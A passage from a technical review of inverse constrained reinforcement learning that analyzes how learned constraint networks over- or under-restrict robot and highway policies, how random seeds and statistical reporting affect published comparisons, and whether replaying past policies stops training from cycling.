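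The product also makes it hard to tell safe episodes from unsafe ones. Suppose an episode's cost is one minus the product of its step scores. A safe episode of 1,000 steps, each scoring 0.99, has a cost of 0.99996. If a hundred of those steps are clearly forbidden instead, the cost is 1, so the policy gains almost nothing by avoiding them. Adding the step costs instead gives 10 for the safe episode and 109 for the unsafe one.

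How much this matters depends on which version the code uses, and the papers are not consistent:

- Anwar and colleagues use the product in the likelihood and in the budget, but their gradient for the network is a sum over steps. Their settings also list a discount factor for costs and a network that predicts future costs, which suggests that policy training adds up per-step costs.
- The benchmark paper defines the cost as one minus the product and describes it as stricter than a sum. Its pseudocode records a cost at each step and computes a total.
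- Gaurav and colleagues use a discounted sum throughout.
- The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the cost as the sum of −log ζ. This is the product on a logarithmic scale, so it keeps growing with each bad step instead of levelling off at 1.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) avoids the problem by forbidding a state only if its own score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a state that scores 0.99 is allowed however long the episode is.

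The product is therefore mainly a danger for someone who implements the published formulas literally. A sum is less dangerous, but errors still accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step adds up to about 1 over a long episode, the same total as one certain violation on the first step.

### A budget that no policy can meet

Accumulated errors do the most harm when the budget is zero. No policy can meet that budget, because the network's last layer is a sigmoid, a function whose output is always greater than 0 and less than 1. The proof by Anwar and colleagues that the multiplier method recovers the intended policy requires at least one trajectory within the budget, so it does not apply in this case.

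When no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier λ rises for as long as training lasts, and tiny cost differences between safe places start to matter. Suppose place A gives a reward of 0.6 per step at a cost of 0.010, and place B gives 0.1 at a cost of 0.004. Both are safe, and A is clearly better at λ = 1, but the agent prefers B once λ passes 83. If λ starts at 1 with a step size of 0.1 and the agent's total cost is 1 per episode, this takes about 820 updates. The policy then behaves as if A were forbidden, even though the constraint network has not changed.

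According to the survey, a hard constraint sets the budget to the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which earlier work commonly takes to be zero. A sigmoid network's lowest cost is above zero, so setting the budget to the true minimum would leave at least one trajectory feasible. However, the minimum changes whenever the network does, and the learner would have to estimate it again each time. Using the expert's current cost as the budget, as Kim and colleagues do, is simpler and guarantees that the expert's policy is feasible.

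### Safe states pushed in both directions

As the policy improves, it visits more of the same states as the expert. Training then tries to raise and lower the scores of those states at the same time. Gaurav and colleagues analyze this for their own loss, which raises the cost of the agent's trajectories and adds a penalty only when the expert's cost exceeds the budget. There are two cases:

- If the expert's cost is within the budget, the penalty is zero. Any expert-like trajectories in the agent's data then raise the cost of the expert's own states, with nothing to oppose the change.
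- If the expert's cost is over the budget, the penalty lowers the cost of those states while the agent's data raise it. The two gradients partly cancel, so learning takes more iterations.

The likelihood method has a similar problem. Suppose the expert visits a state e times per episode and the policy visits it m times. Anwar and colleagues weight the policy's data by the ratio of the new score to the old one, to correct for samples from an older policy. If each state had its own independent score and the updates in one round ran to completion, the score would settle at

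new score = old score × e/m

with an upper limit of 1. For a state that only the policy visits, e is zero and the score falls to 0, as it should. But if the expert visits a safe state 10 times and the policy visits it 11 times, a score of 0.9 drops to 0.82. If the imbalance lasts for ten rounds, the score drops to 0.35. The policy may respond by visiting the state less often, which would correct the error. It may not do so if the state is on the only good route.

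Gaurav and colleagues reduce the overlap by training a separate model to recognize expert-like data and giving such data less weight. They describe the improvement as minor. According to the survey, overlap can slow training and cause safe states to be misclassified. The survey also describes an alternative that first picks out the policy data that are reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on those and the expert data.

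### Scores that get stuck

A sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so a network with extreme scores may hardly respond to new data. Whether it gets stuck depends on the loss. This table gives the strength of the push on z, the number that goes into the sigmoid:

| Term in the loss | Strength of the push | Score near 0 | Score near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log ζ | 1 − ζ | Strong | Almost none |
| log(1 − ζ) | ζ | Almost none | Strong |
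| ζ itself | ζ(1 − ζ) | Almost none | Almost none |

The likelihood method uses log ζ, where ζ is the network's score for a state, for both the expert's data and the policy's. The correction is strong when the network wrongly forbids a state that the expert visits, but weak when it wrongly allows a state that the policy exploits. At a score of 0.9999, the correction has only 0.0001 of its full strength. Saturation therefore favours the form of collapse in which the network forbids almost nothing.

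An ordinary classifier uses log ζ for the expert's data and log(1 − ζ) for the policy's, so its gradient stays strong for both kinds of mistake. Gaurav and colleagues use the sigmoid output directly as the cost, which corresponds to the last row of the table, so their network can in principle get stuck at either end of the sigmoid. Penalizing large weights (an L2 penalty) makes extreme values of z less likely.

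### Penalties with no fixed size

The log ζ penalty in GAIL-constraint is 0.7 per step at a score of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million. Anwar and colleagues left it unbounded because an infinite penalty would enforce a hard constraint. But the discriminator makes mistakes, and when it wrongly gives a score near zero, the penalty can outweigh any reward in the task. GAIL-constraint has no multiplier to shrink the penalty once the policy is safe.

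The penalty also applies to good behaviour. A fully trained classifier gives a state the score e/(e + m), which is 0.5 when the policy matches the expert. Every step then incurs a penalty of 0.7, even in states the expert visits constantly. If the task reward per step is smaller than the penalty and the agent can end the episode early, it gets a higher return by doing so. This may be why GAIL-constraint had no violations but very little reward on the benchmark's walking task, where a fall ends the episode.

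Methods with a multiplier have a different scale problem, because the policy depends only on the product λc. A cost of 0.8 with λ = 1.25 gives a penalty of 1, and so does a cost of 0.08 with λ = 12.5. The policy is the same in both cases, but in the second the network gives the forbidden step a score of 0.92. Anyone using a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that the network classifies the step as allowed.

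Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget and learn only the cost. This settles the scale if the cost can take any value, but their network cannot output a cost above 1. The survey notes a related difficulty for methods that learn a combined reward r − λc. Extracting the cost c requires the correct multiplier λ, and finding λ means solving the original constrained problem.

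Shrinking costs also slow the multiplier λ. If the cost and the budget both shrink by a factor of ten, λ has to climb ten times as high in steps a tenth of the size, which takes a hundred times as many updates. If the budget stays fixed while the cost shrinks, the policy's cost can drop below the budget. λ then falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

### Constraints that fail on a new robot

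Anwar and colleagues provided the clearest early evidence of over-restriction in 2021, when they transferred learned constraints from one robot to another. They trained constraint networks on Ant using three methods: their own, GAIL-constraint, and a binary classifier that distinguishes the expert's trajectories from the agent's. They then froze the networks and trained new agents to obey them. The new agents were an Ant with two of its four legs disabled and Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. Because Point has a different body, they retrained the networks for it on x and y coordinates alone.

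Only the agents that used constraints from the paper's own method reached expert-level performance. Agents that used either baseline network had no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent that knew nothing about the constraint. Even that agent earns little, because the test environment ends an episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both baselines forbid too many state-action pairs.

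On the original Ant task, GAIL-constraint performed as well as the paper's own method. A network that has learned to keep the agent where the expert went works well until the task requires going somewhere else. The Point agent's circular path is a likely example, since it may cross ground that the Ant expert never covered.

The classifier's resting score of 0.5 is a more likely cause of the failure than the unlimited log penalty, which can't explain it because all the new agents trained with a multiplier and used only the frozen scores. The settings list a budget of zero for both new robots, so a network that puts a substantial cost on every step would drive the multiplier up quickly. The test covers one source robot and one kind of wall, with five seeds.

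### GAIL-constraint on the highway

The same trade-off appears without any transfer in the benchmark's highway tasks. Liu and colleagues divided drone recordings of German motorways into 3,041 driving scenarios. The agent drives one car among the recorded traffic. One task limits its speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

| Method | Speed: violation rate | Speed: feasible reward | Distance: violation rate | Distance: feasible reward |
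|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-constraint | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Binary classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |

GAIL-constraint had the fewest violations and by far the lowest reward. Its reward was consistently low, with a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 10 to 12 for the other methods. Liu and colleagues blame adding penalties directly to the reward. They also found that cars using GAIL-constraint left the road much more often than those using the other methods.

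The low violation rate may be partly an artefact, because a car that leaves the road early has less time to speed or tailgate. If leaving the road ends the episode, the constant penalty described above would also encourage the policy to leave early. The experiment is good evidence that GAIL-constraint produces poor policies on this task, but it doesn't show that the discriminator forbids too much.

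On the same kind of highway data, Gaurav and colleagues plotted the learned cost, averaged over five seeds, against the car's speed and its gap to the car in front, and marked the combinations that appear in the expert's driving. Both GAIL-constraint and the 2021 method gave a high cost to more of the expert's states than Gaurav and colleagues' method did. Those states are acceptable by definition, so the problem is not just a weak policy, and the constraint network itself is too restrictive.

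### The preference for small constraints

The usual defence against over-restriction predates constraint networks. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) suggested either restricting the search to a list of plausible constraints or penalizing a constraint for its size, so that the best-fitting constraint doesn't forbid everything outside the demonstrations. Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one barely improves the match with the demonstrations.

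On a 9 × 9 grid, lowering the stopping threshold increased the number of false constraints, while adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints could match the demonstrated behaviour closely even though many were false, so a good match with the expert is weak evidence that the constraints are right.

Anwar and colleagues turned the size penalty into a term for the network's objective:

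R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum runs over trajectories from both the expert and the current policy, and δ is 0.5 for HalfCheetah and 0.6 for Ant. Their conference poster describes the term as a penalty on over-constraining. The survey prints it with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized. That would reward large constraints, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

A simplified version, which penalizes each step separately, makes it possible to work out what the term can prevent. At the start of a round, the push on the log of a state's score is then

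e − m + δ(e + m)ζ

The push is always negative for a state that only the policy visits, because δ and ζ are both below 1, so the regularizer does not stop the network from forbidding a state that the expert avoids. For a state with a score near 1, the push turns negative only if the policy visits the state more than three times as often as the expert when δ = 0.5, or more than four times as often when δ = 0.6. In the earlier example with 10 and 11 visits, the regularizer easily outweighs the small imbalance and keeps the state allowed.

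It is much less useful once a constraint has collapsed. In the same example, it can no longer reverse the decline if the score is below about 0.1. The published formula makes this worse because the strength of its push is proportional to the score of the whole episode. At 0.99 per step over 1,000 steps, the push is about 0.00004 of its full strength. In a new network with scores around 0.5, it is effectively zero. Averaging over steps avoids this.

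The regularizer also doesn't directly affect regions that neither the expert nor the policy visits, so it can't reliably remove false constraints there. A new robot or task would need those constraints removed. If δ is too large, the regularizer encourages the opposite collapse, because it rewards the network for allowing more.

The benchmark's grid experiments support this. Liu and colleagues compared learned constraints with the true ones on four 7 × 7 maps. In most settings the learned set was larger than the true one, even though most methods produced policies that matched the expert well. Two methods included a size penalty, but Liu and colleagues describe its impact as limited.

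### Over-restriction in work since 2025

Some of what looks like over-restriction may be correct. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, which is larger than the set in which the agent has already failed. A car ten metres from a tree at motorway speed has not crashed, but no driver could stop it in time, so a careful expert never gets into that position.

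Such a network forbids more states than the true constraint does, so its constraint error is higher. This does not restrict a safe driver of that car, who could not have used the extra states anyway. It becomes a problem when the constraint is applied to a different vehicle. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of the forbidden states, and a heavier one would need a wider margin. The paper therefore warns against naively transferring learned constraints between systems with different dynamics.

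In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported some learned constraints that were too strict and others that were too loose. They tested ICSDICE, which learns from fixed recordings without running the robot, on two tasks where the only unknown in the constraint was the position of a wall. The true position was x = −3 in both tasks. ICSDICE put the wall at −1.23 on HalfCheetah, which forbids almost two units of safe ground, and at −3.99 on Ant, which allows about one unit of forbidden ground. Zhang and colleagues' own method put it at −2.98 on HalfCheetah and at −2.05 on Ant, which is too strict.

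This constraint had no sigmoid to saturate and no per-step scores to multiply, so a learned constraint can be too strict or too lax without either mechanism. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the estimates to ICSDICE's objective, which compares how often policies visit each state. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and the comparison covers only two tasks.

A constraint represented by a neural network can also collapse in the opposite way. In one design, the network has no sigmoid and a negative output means "allowed", so it could fit the demonstrations trivially by giving every expert step a large negative value. A penalty on the size of the output guards against this.

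Their maze experiments also show how an evaluation can miss collapse. To compare methods with different output scales, they mark the 15% of grid positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. Their method's forbidden region overlapped the true one much more than ICSDICE's did, with average scores of 0.71 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this procedure fixes the region's size in advance, the score measures only its location and shape. A network that put a high cost on the entire maze could still score well if its highest costs were in the right places.

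## How much does the random seed decide?

On several standard tasks, changing the random seed changes the result about as much as changing the method. The same method can produce a good policy under one seed and a failed one under another. Most papers report only an average over three to ten seeds, so readers have to infer the failure rate from the error margins.

### The spread within single studies

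The standard deviation is easy to confuse with the standard error. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically lie from their average. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, estimates how far that average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds.

A table in the benchmark's appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of the feasible reward for each robot task. The table includes variational ICRL (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues proposed alongside the benchmark. VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

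| Task | GAIL-constraint | Binary classifier | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478 ± 417 | 870 ± 499 | 3,025 ± 1,365 | 3,806 ± 512 |
| Ant | 7,214 ± 993 | 11,956 ± 1,981 | 8,546 ± 1,262 | 13,670 ± 2,512 |
| Pendulum | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 5.73 ± 5.60 | 1.02 ± 1.63 | 6.64 ± 4.45 |
| Walker | 28 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 127 ± 52 | 93 ± 94 |
| Swimmer | 578 ± 148 | 142 ± 152 | 64 ± 108 | 191 ± 155 |

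In five of the twenty entries, the standard deviation is larger than the mean or within 3% of it. Rewards on the pendulum task cannot be negative, so a few good runs must account for most of such an average. For example, four runs at 0.3 and one at 3.9 would give almost exactly MECL's 1.02 ± 1.63, although none of the five would be close to 1.02.

A small spread across seeds can mean that a method fails consistently. GAIL-constraint's result on the pendulum, 0.85 ± 0.02, varied so little because its policies broke the constraint in every episode. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the 2021 method on Ant, its constraint error was 0.41 ± 0.00, so it failed in much the same way under all five seeds.

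In the HalfCheetah comparison, chance could explain why the 2021 method matched the expert's behaviour more closely. The gap in mismatch is 2.7, with a standard error of about 4.0, so another five seeds could easily reverse the order. The gap of 0.30 in constraint error is hard to attribute to chance, because its standard error is about 0.08.

The bands in the plots by Anwar and colleagues show standard errors. The standard deviation between individual runs is about 3.2 times as large for the ten-seed robot tasks and 2.2 times as large for the five-seed gridworld.

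### Why runs drift apart

The 2021 method starts both networks with random weights. The first policy therefore trains against a meaningless constraint, and the constraint network then learns from the data that policy generates. The resulting constraint affects how the next policy behaves, which determines the next batch of data.

In one hypothetical run on HalfCheetah, the policy quickly learns to run backward, and the constraint network learns to forbid negative positions. In another, the policy is still moving around near the starting point when its first round of training ends. The expert also passed through that area but spent less time there, so the network lowers the area's scores even though it is safe. The second policy then has to learn to run while being penalized whenever it is near the start.

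Published results suggest that this feedback is only part of the explanation. On HalfCheetah, the constraint error of Gaurav and colleagues' method was 0.05 ± 0.00, so the network learned nearly the same constraint every time. The method's mismatch with the expert still varied widely, at 10.16 ± 7.49, which must have come mostly from policy training. On a cart-and-pole task where the agent has to move right, the 2021 method's constraint error varied widely, at 0.21 ± 0.16, but its mismatch with the expert was consistently high, at 12.32 ± 0.48.

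Ordinary reinforcement learning can also vary this much without constraint learning. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained plain PPO on a task where the agent earns reward by circling and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary. Under settings with few training steps, the cost was 250 ± 218 over three seeds. Under a second group of settings it was 409 ± 3, so the cost varied less but the agent was less safe on average.

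Hugessen and colleagues suspect that early training leaves a lasting bias. The true reward is available from the start while the learned cost keeps changing, so the policy may first learn to ignore the constraint. They tried to reduce this bias by periodically resetting the network's last layer. Resetting alone barely changed the reward and slightly raised the violation rate, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

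### How a summary can hide a failed run

Suppose four runs score 100 and one scores 0. The usual statistics describe these five runs very differently:

| Statistic | Value | Effect of the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | Suggests that all runs were fairly good |
| Standard deviation | 45 | Large, but looks like general noise |
| Standard error | 20 | Smaller, and shrinks further with more seeds |
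| Interquartile mean | 100 | None |
| Bootstrapped 95% interval for the interquartile mean | 33 to 100 | Lowers the bottom end |

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With five runs, standard software drops the best and the worst, so the average leaves out a single failed run. Hugessen and colleagues also pool 25 runs from five tasks with five seeds each. The calculation then drops six runs at each end, so the six worst could be complete failures without affecting the result.

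To compute a bootstrapped interval, a program draws five runs from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. In 26% of draws the failed run appears at least twice, so trimming one run at each end leaves at least one copy of it. This is why the interval reaches down to 33.

If all five runs happen to succeed, every bootstrap resample is also perfect and the interval is 100 to 100, because resampling cannot produce failures that aren't in the data.

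Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and more precise than the median. That makes sense for comparing typical performance on video games, but outliers matter most for a method meant to keep a robot out of a forbidden area. Their other recommendations, publishing the result of every run and plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, suit this purpose better.

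### What five seeds can miss

If one run in five fails, the chance that five seeds show no failure is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten seeds it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The last column below gives the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would still be 5%.

| Seeds | Chance of seeing no failure if one run in five fails | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
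| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

Five runs without a failure are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. A 95% chance of catching a failure that affects one run in five requires 14 seeds. Comparing methods is even harder. If two methods both fail in one run out of five, and each gets five seeds, their failure counts will differ 68% of the time.

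Experiments outside ICRL also suggest that five runs are too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of confidence interval from 10 runs of a standard algorithm on a small navigation task. Four of the intervals did not contain the average of 250 runs. In that example, bootstrapped intervals became accurate at about 20 runs, and the estimated average became accurate at about 30.

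Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found bootstrapped intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, but reliable from about ten when they pooled all the games. Pooling helps because it provides 260 scores instead of ten. Intervals for a single task with few runs are less useful, and most ICRL tables report each task separately.

Liu and colleagues publish their list of seeds, which makes a run easier to repeat but does not show how the method performs with other seeds. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a fixed list may favour some algorithms. Even the same seed can give different results on a graphics processor, because some of its calculations are not fully repeatable.

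### A hundred test episodes are not a hundred runs

Liu and colleagues mark which differences from VICRL are statistically significant "in 100 runs". Those runs are test episodes from a single seed, and the published p-values are averages over the five seeds. Each seed's p-value comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the results of two methods and calculates how likely such lopsided differences would be if the methods were equally good.

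The averaged p-value for the difference in violation rates between MECL and VICRL on HalfCheetah is 1.52 × 10⁻²³. With the usual approximation, this is the lowest value the test can give for 100 pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, and it occurs only when one method violates the constraint in all 100 episodes and the other in none. For the average to be this low, every comparison must have had that result. Yet MECL's overall violation rate was 40%, which suggests that it violated the constraint in every episode of some comparisons and in none of the others.

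Most likely, two of the five MECL policies violated the constraint in every episode and the other three never did. VICRL had no violations, so for those three seeds there was no difference to test, and the software probably left them out of the average. The appendix gives MECL's violation rate as 0.40 ± 0.24, which fits this explanation if 0.24 is a variance. A result that is 1 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Most of the other margins for violation rates on the robot tasks also look like variances.

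If this is right, the evidence is that two MECL runs failed and no VICRL runs did. If the two methods were equally reliable and two of the ten runs failed by chance, both failures would be MECL runs 22% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that VICRL is safer, even though the p-value has 22 zeros after the decimal point.

The same procedure could find a method significantly different from itself. For example, suppose a method that fails completely in 40% of runs is tested against itself with two sets of five seeds. In 48% of pairs, one run fails and the other does not, which gives the minimum p-value. There is a 96% chance that this happens in at least one of the five pairs, and if the software skips pairs without a difference, the average p-value is then tiny.

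The reward comparisons have a similar problem. If the margins in the benchmark's reward table are standard deviations across seeds, as its methods section says, two of the differences marked as significant are small relative to the noise:

- On HalfCheetah, VICRL beats MECL by 781, with a standard error of about 650.
- On Walker, MECL beats VICRL by 33, with a standard error of about 48.

Seed variation is unlikely to explain some other results. VICRL leads MECL by about four standard errors on Ant and the binary classifier by about nine on HalfCheetah. The main table marks the classifier's violation rate on HalfCheetah as significantly higher than VICRL's, but the appendix gives an average p-value of 0.079, above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

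Applying the test to seeds instead of episodes would be correct, but five seeds are not enough for it. Even if one method won under all five, the two-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.0625.

### When intervals overlap

Hugessen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating their intervals across seeds. They tested GAIL-constraint, MECL and five variants of their own simpler method on the benchmark's robot tasks, and found high variance for every method. In three of the five tasks, at least one variant had a violation rate similar to MECL's and a feasible reward whose interval did not overlap with MECL's. In the other two tasks, the intervals overlapped for both measures.

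"At least one variant" is a generous standard, because five variants give five chances of a lucky result. Overlapping intervals, though, do not show that two methods are equal. Suppose two averages differ by 3 and each has a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals extend about 2 in each direction, so they overlap. But the standard error of the difference is only about 1.4, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise calculating an interval for the difference itself.

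The results are clearer when Hugessen and colleagues pool all five tasks. Their full method then beats MECL on all four summary statistics for feasible reward and on three of four for violation rate. These pooled results support a claim about average performance across the benchmark, but not about any particular task. Hugessen and colleagues say that reducing the variance within each environment is a priority for future work.

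### Seed counts since 2025

Seed counts have not grown much. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) averaged over five seeds, as the benchmark did. In 2025, *ILCL* used ten seeds for its navigation tasks and five each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg. It pooled 1,000 evaluation trajectories from each policy, so the 5,000 trajectories for the wiping task come from only five training runs.

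Papadopoulos and Vouros used three seeds and 40 test episodes in 2026. Their method, SafeQIL, builds safety into the policy's value estimates instead of learning an explicit constraint. They report that it is safer than the 2021 method on all four of their tasks. On one, where a simulated car has to press buttons, the costs were 70 ± 73 for SafeQIL and 222 ± 174 for the 2021 method under one of its two settings. The gap of 152 has a standard error of about 109, so three seeds are too few to tell which method is safer there. The gap is much clearer on the circling task, where the costs were 29 ± 8 and 178 ± 7 under the same settings.

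Computing time is one reason for the low seed counts, though the time needed is not extreme. Liu and colleagues needed two to four hours per seed for a robot task and 10 to 12 for a driving task. Thirty seeds of one method on one robot task would take 60 to 120 machine-hours, and the runs can be done in parallel. Comparing four methods on all five robot tasks, with thirty seeds each, would take 1,200 to 2,400 machine-hours.

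## Does replaying past policies stop the cycling?

Replaying past policies ends the cycle in the three-route example, because the constraint network then learns from routes A and B together. Two ICRL papers test replay by removing the replay memory from their methods. In both, the memory helped on some tasks and made little difference on easier ones. Replay doesn't fully solve the problem, because the memory can fill up with the wrong data.

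### The three routes with a memory

The learner still forbids any route that a policy took and the expert did not, but it now considers every round so far.

| Round | Forbidden while the policy trains | Route the policy takes | Routes in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A, B |
| 3 | A and B | C | A, B, C |

The expert also takes C, so C stays allowed, and the policy has no better option.

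Replaying past policies is similar to fictitious play in game theory, where each player chooses the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. In ICRL, only the constraint network does this, and the policy still responds to the latest constraint.

No-regret learning provides a measure of the benefit of replaying past policies. In each round, a constraint's score is the policy's cost under that constraint minus the expert's. The learner's regret is the total score the best single constraint would have had over all rounds, minus the total score of the constraints the learner used. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does.

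Suppose the learner scores 1 in a round if the policy takes a forbidden route, and 0 otherwise. The policy always avoids whatever is forbidden at the time, so the learner scores 0 in every round. A fixed ban on A and B would have scored 1 in each round where the policy took either route. Without a memory, the policy takes one of them in every round, so the average regret stays at 1. With a memory, the policy takes one of them only in the first two rounds, so the average regret after N rounds is 2/N, or 0.1 after 20 rounds.

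### Ruling out every stored policy

Gaurav and colleagues start with an empty set of policies, Π, and repeat two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose cost is within the budget β, and add it to Π.
2. Find the cost function that makes the cheapest policy in Π as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's cost within β.

The second step is a max-min problem:

max over c, min over π in Π: J(π, c) subject to J(πE, c) ≤ β

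If even the cheapest stored policy costs more than β, they are all forbidden, and the first step has to find a new one. According to their theorem, this procedure ends with the expert's policy, provided that no other policy earns exactly the same reward. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- **The reward is never negative.** Gaurav and colleagues consider this harmless, because adding a constant to every reward makes it positive. That is true if all episodes have the same length. If a fall ends the episode, the constant also pays the agent for staying upright, which can change which policy is best.
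- **There are finitely many policies.** This is true on a computer, where numbers have limited precision. But a 7 × 7 grid with eight moves per cell already has more than 10⁴⁴ policies, even if each cell always gets the same move, and in the worst case the procedure tries them all.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure stops finding new policies before it finds the expert's. The last policy is in Π and within the budget, so even the best cost function leaves the cheapest stored policy at or below β. Now consider a cost function that simply charges for reward:

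c(s, a) = β · r(s, a) / J(πE, r)

Under this function the expert's cost is exactly β, so the expert is allowed. Every stored policy earned more than the expert, because the expert's policy was always available in the first step, which found something better. Every stored policy therefore costs more than β, which is a contradiction. In the three-route example, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and a budget of 0.3, the routes cost 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so only C is within the budget.

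The cost function in this argument does not encode where the walls are. The theorem's guarantee applies to the policy on the training task, and the learned constraint could still be wrong for another task.

The procedure also must stop once it finds C. With C in the set, no permitted cost function can raise the cost of the lowest-cost policy in the set above β. Assigning a cost of exactly β to all three routes is then as good a solution as any, and it allows A again. The practical algorithm has a stopping rule that compares where the latest policy and the expert go, but it updates the constraint once more before checking.

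### Replacing the cheapest policy with an average

The max-min problem is hard to solve because it combines a discrete choice between policies with a continuous search over cost functions. In practice, Gaurav and colleagues solve a simpler problem, maximizing the average cost of a weighted mixture of the stored policies. This loses the guarantee because the average can be high while one of the policies still has a low cost.

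For example, suppose the expert visits squares x and y once each, and its total cost must not exceed 1. Policy P visits x three times, policy Q visits y three times, and both earn more than the expert. A cost of 0.5 on each square would rule out both policies, since each would total 1.5, while the expert would total 1 and stay within the limit. The max-min update finds these costs.

The mixture update may not stop the cycling, even though it keeps every past policy. If P makes up 60% of the mixture, the average cost is highest when x costs 1 and y costs 0, so Q has zero cost. The learner then adds copies of Q until Q makes up most of the mixture. The cost moves to y, P has zero cost again, and the cycle repeats.

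Their algorithm still converged, possibly because the network takes only 20 to 25 small training passes per round. If that keeps it from jumping from one extreme to the other, it may stay near the even split that rules out both policies.

### Giving less weight to expert-like data

Gaurav and colleagues recognize expert-like data with a normalizing flow, a separate network that they train before the first round to estimate how probable a state-action pair is in the expert's data. They count a step as unlike the expert if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average, and they weight each trajectory by the share of its steps that are unlike the expert.

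The algorithm applies the weights twice. It draws policies with more unusual trajectories more often, then counts each trajectory in proportion to its own weight. Suppose 80% of the steps on routes A and B are unlike the expert's. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% of the expert's own steps also exceed the cutoff, so C has a weight of about 0.16. With one policy for each route in the set, C's share of the total falls from 33% to about 2%.

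A policy that copies the expert except for a brief violation also gets little weight. If 3 steps out of 50 cross a forbidden area, the trajectory's weight is only about 0.21. Such a policy may be the last one left for the learner to rule out.

### What happened without the mixture

Gaurav and colleagues compared three versions of their method on two grids and two cart-and-pole tasks. One version used only the latest policy, another used a mixture of policies with equal weights, and the third was the full method. They plotted the constraint error after each round.

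On Gridworld A, the version without a mixture diverged or cycled, and both versions with a mixture did better. The equal-weight version had no flow, so its improvement came from the mixture itself. Equal weights converged more slowly than the full method on Gridworld B and on the cart-and-pole task with a limit on each side. Only the task where the cart has to move right showed almost no difference between the two.

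This is good evidence that the mixture can matter, but it comes from small problems and at most ten rounds. The paper gives no numbers for the comparison and does not repeat it on the robots or the highway. The small benefit of the weighting is less certain, because the full method's results varied considerably on the two-sided task.

### A guarantee for one of the rounds

Kim and colleagues also train the constraint against an average of past policies, but they choose it with a no-regret algorithm, such as follow-the-regularized-leader. In each round, this algorithm picks the constraint that would have scored best against all policies so far, after subtracting a regularization term that discourages sudden jumps. In the earlier example, a penalty on squared costs would favour splitting the cost evenly between squares x and y whenever P and Q are about equally common.

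Their guarantee covers at least one round, though not necessarily the last, because the proof bounds an average. It has three steps:

1. The inner loop ensures that each policy costs no more than the expert under the constraint it trained on. The learner's own score is therefore never above zero.
2. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so the best constraint in hindsight scores at least as well as the true one.
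3. The policies' average excess cost under the true constraint is therefore no greater than the average regret.

This bound is exact in the three-route example, where the policies take a forbidden route in two of N rounds and the average regret is 2/N.

The bound is loose for realistic training lengths. Average regret typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.32 per step after ten rounds, or 316 units of cost in a 1,000-step episode. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds on a task with a position limit and 20 on one with a speed limit, so their results are much better than the bound guarantees.

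Their simplest experiments come closest to the convexity that the theorem requires. In these, the learned constraint was a linear function of an ant robot's position or speed. Between the first and tenth rounds, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.052 to 0.000 for position and from 0.249 to 0.006 for speed, averaged over three seeds. Their plots show the constraint settling at the true value. They did not run a version without past policies, so replaying them may not have been necessary on these tasks.

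It is also unclear whether their implementation had one. They train the network by regression for 250 steps per round, with a target of 1 for the learner's data and −1 for the expert's. The theorem requires learner data from all rounds, but they don't specify whether they used all rounds or only the latest. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, which builds on this method, defines the constraint step using only the current policy, which drops the part of the theory that prevents the three-route cycle.

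### Storing forbidden states

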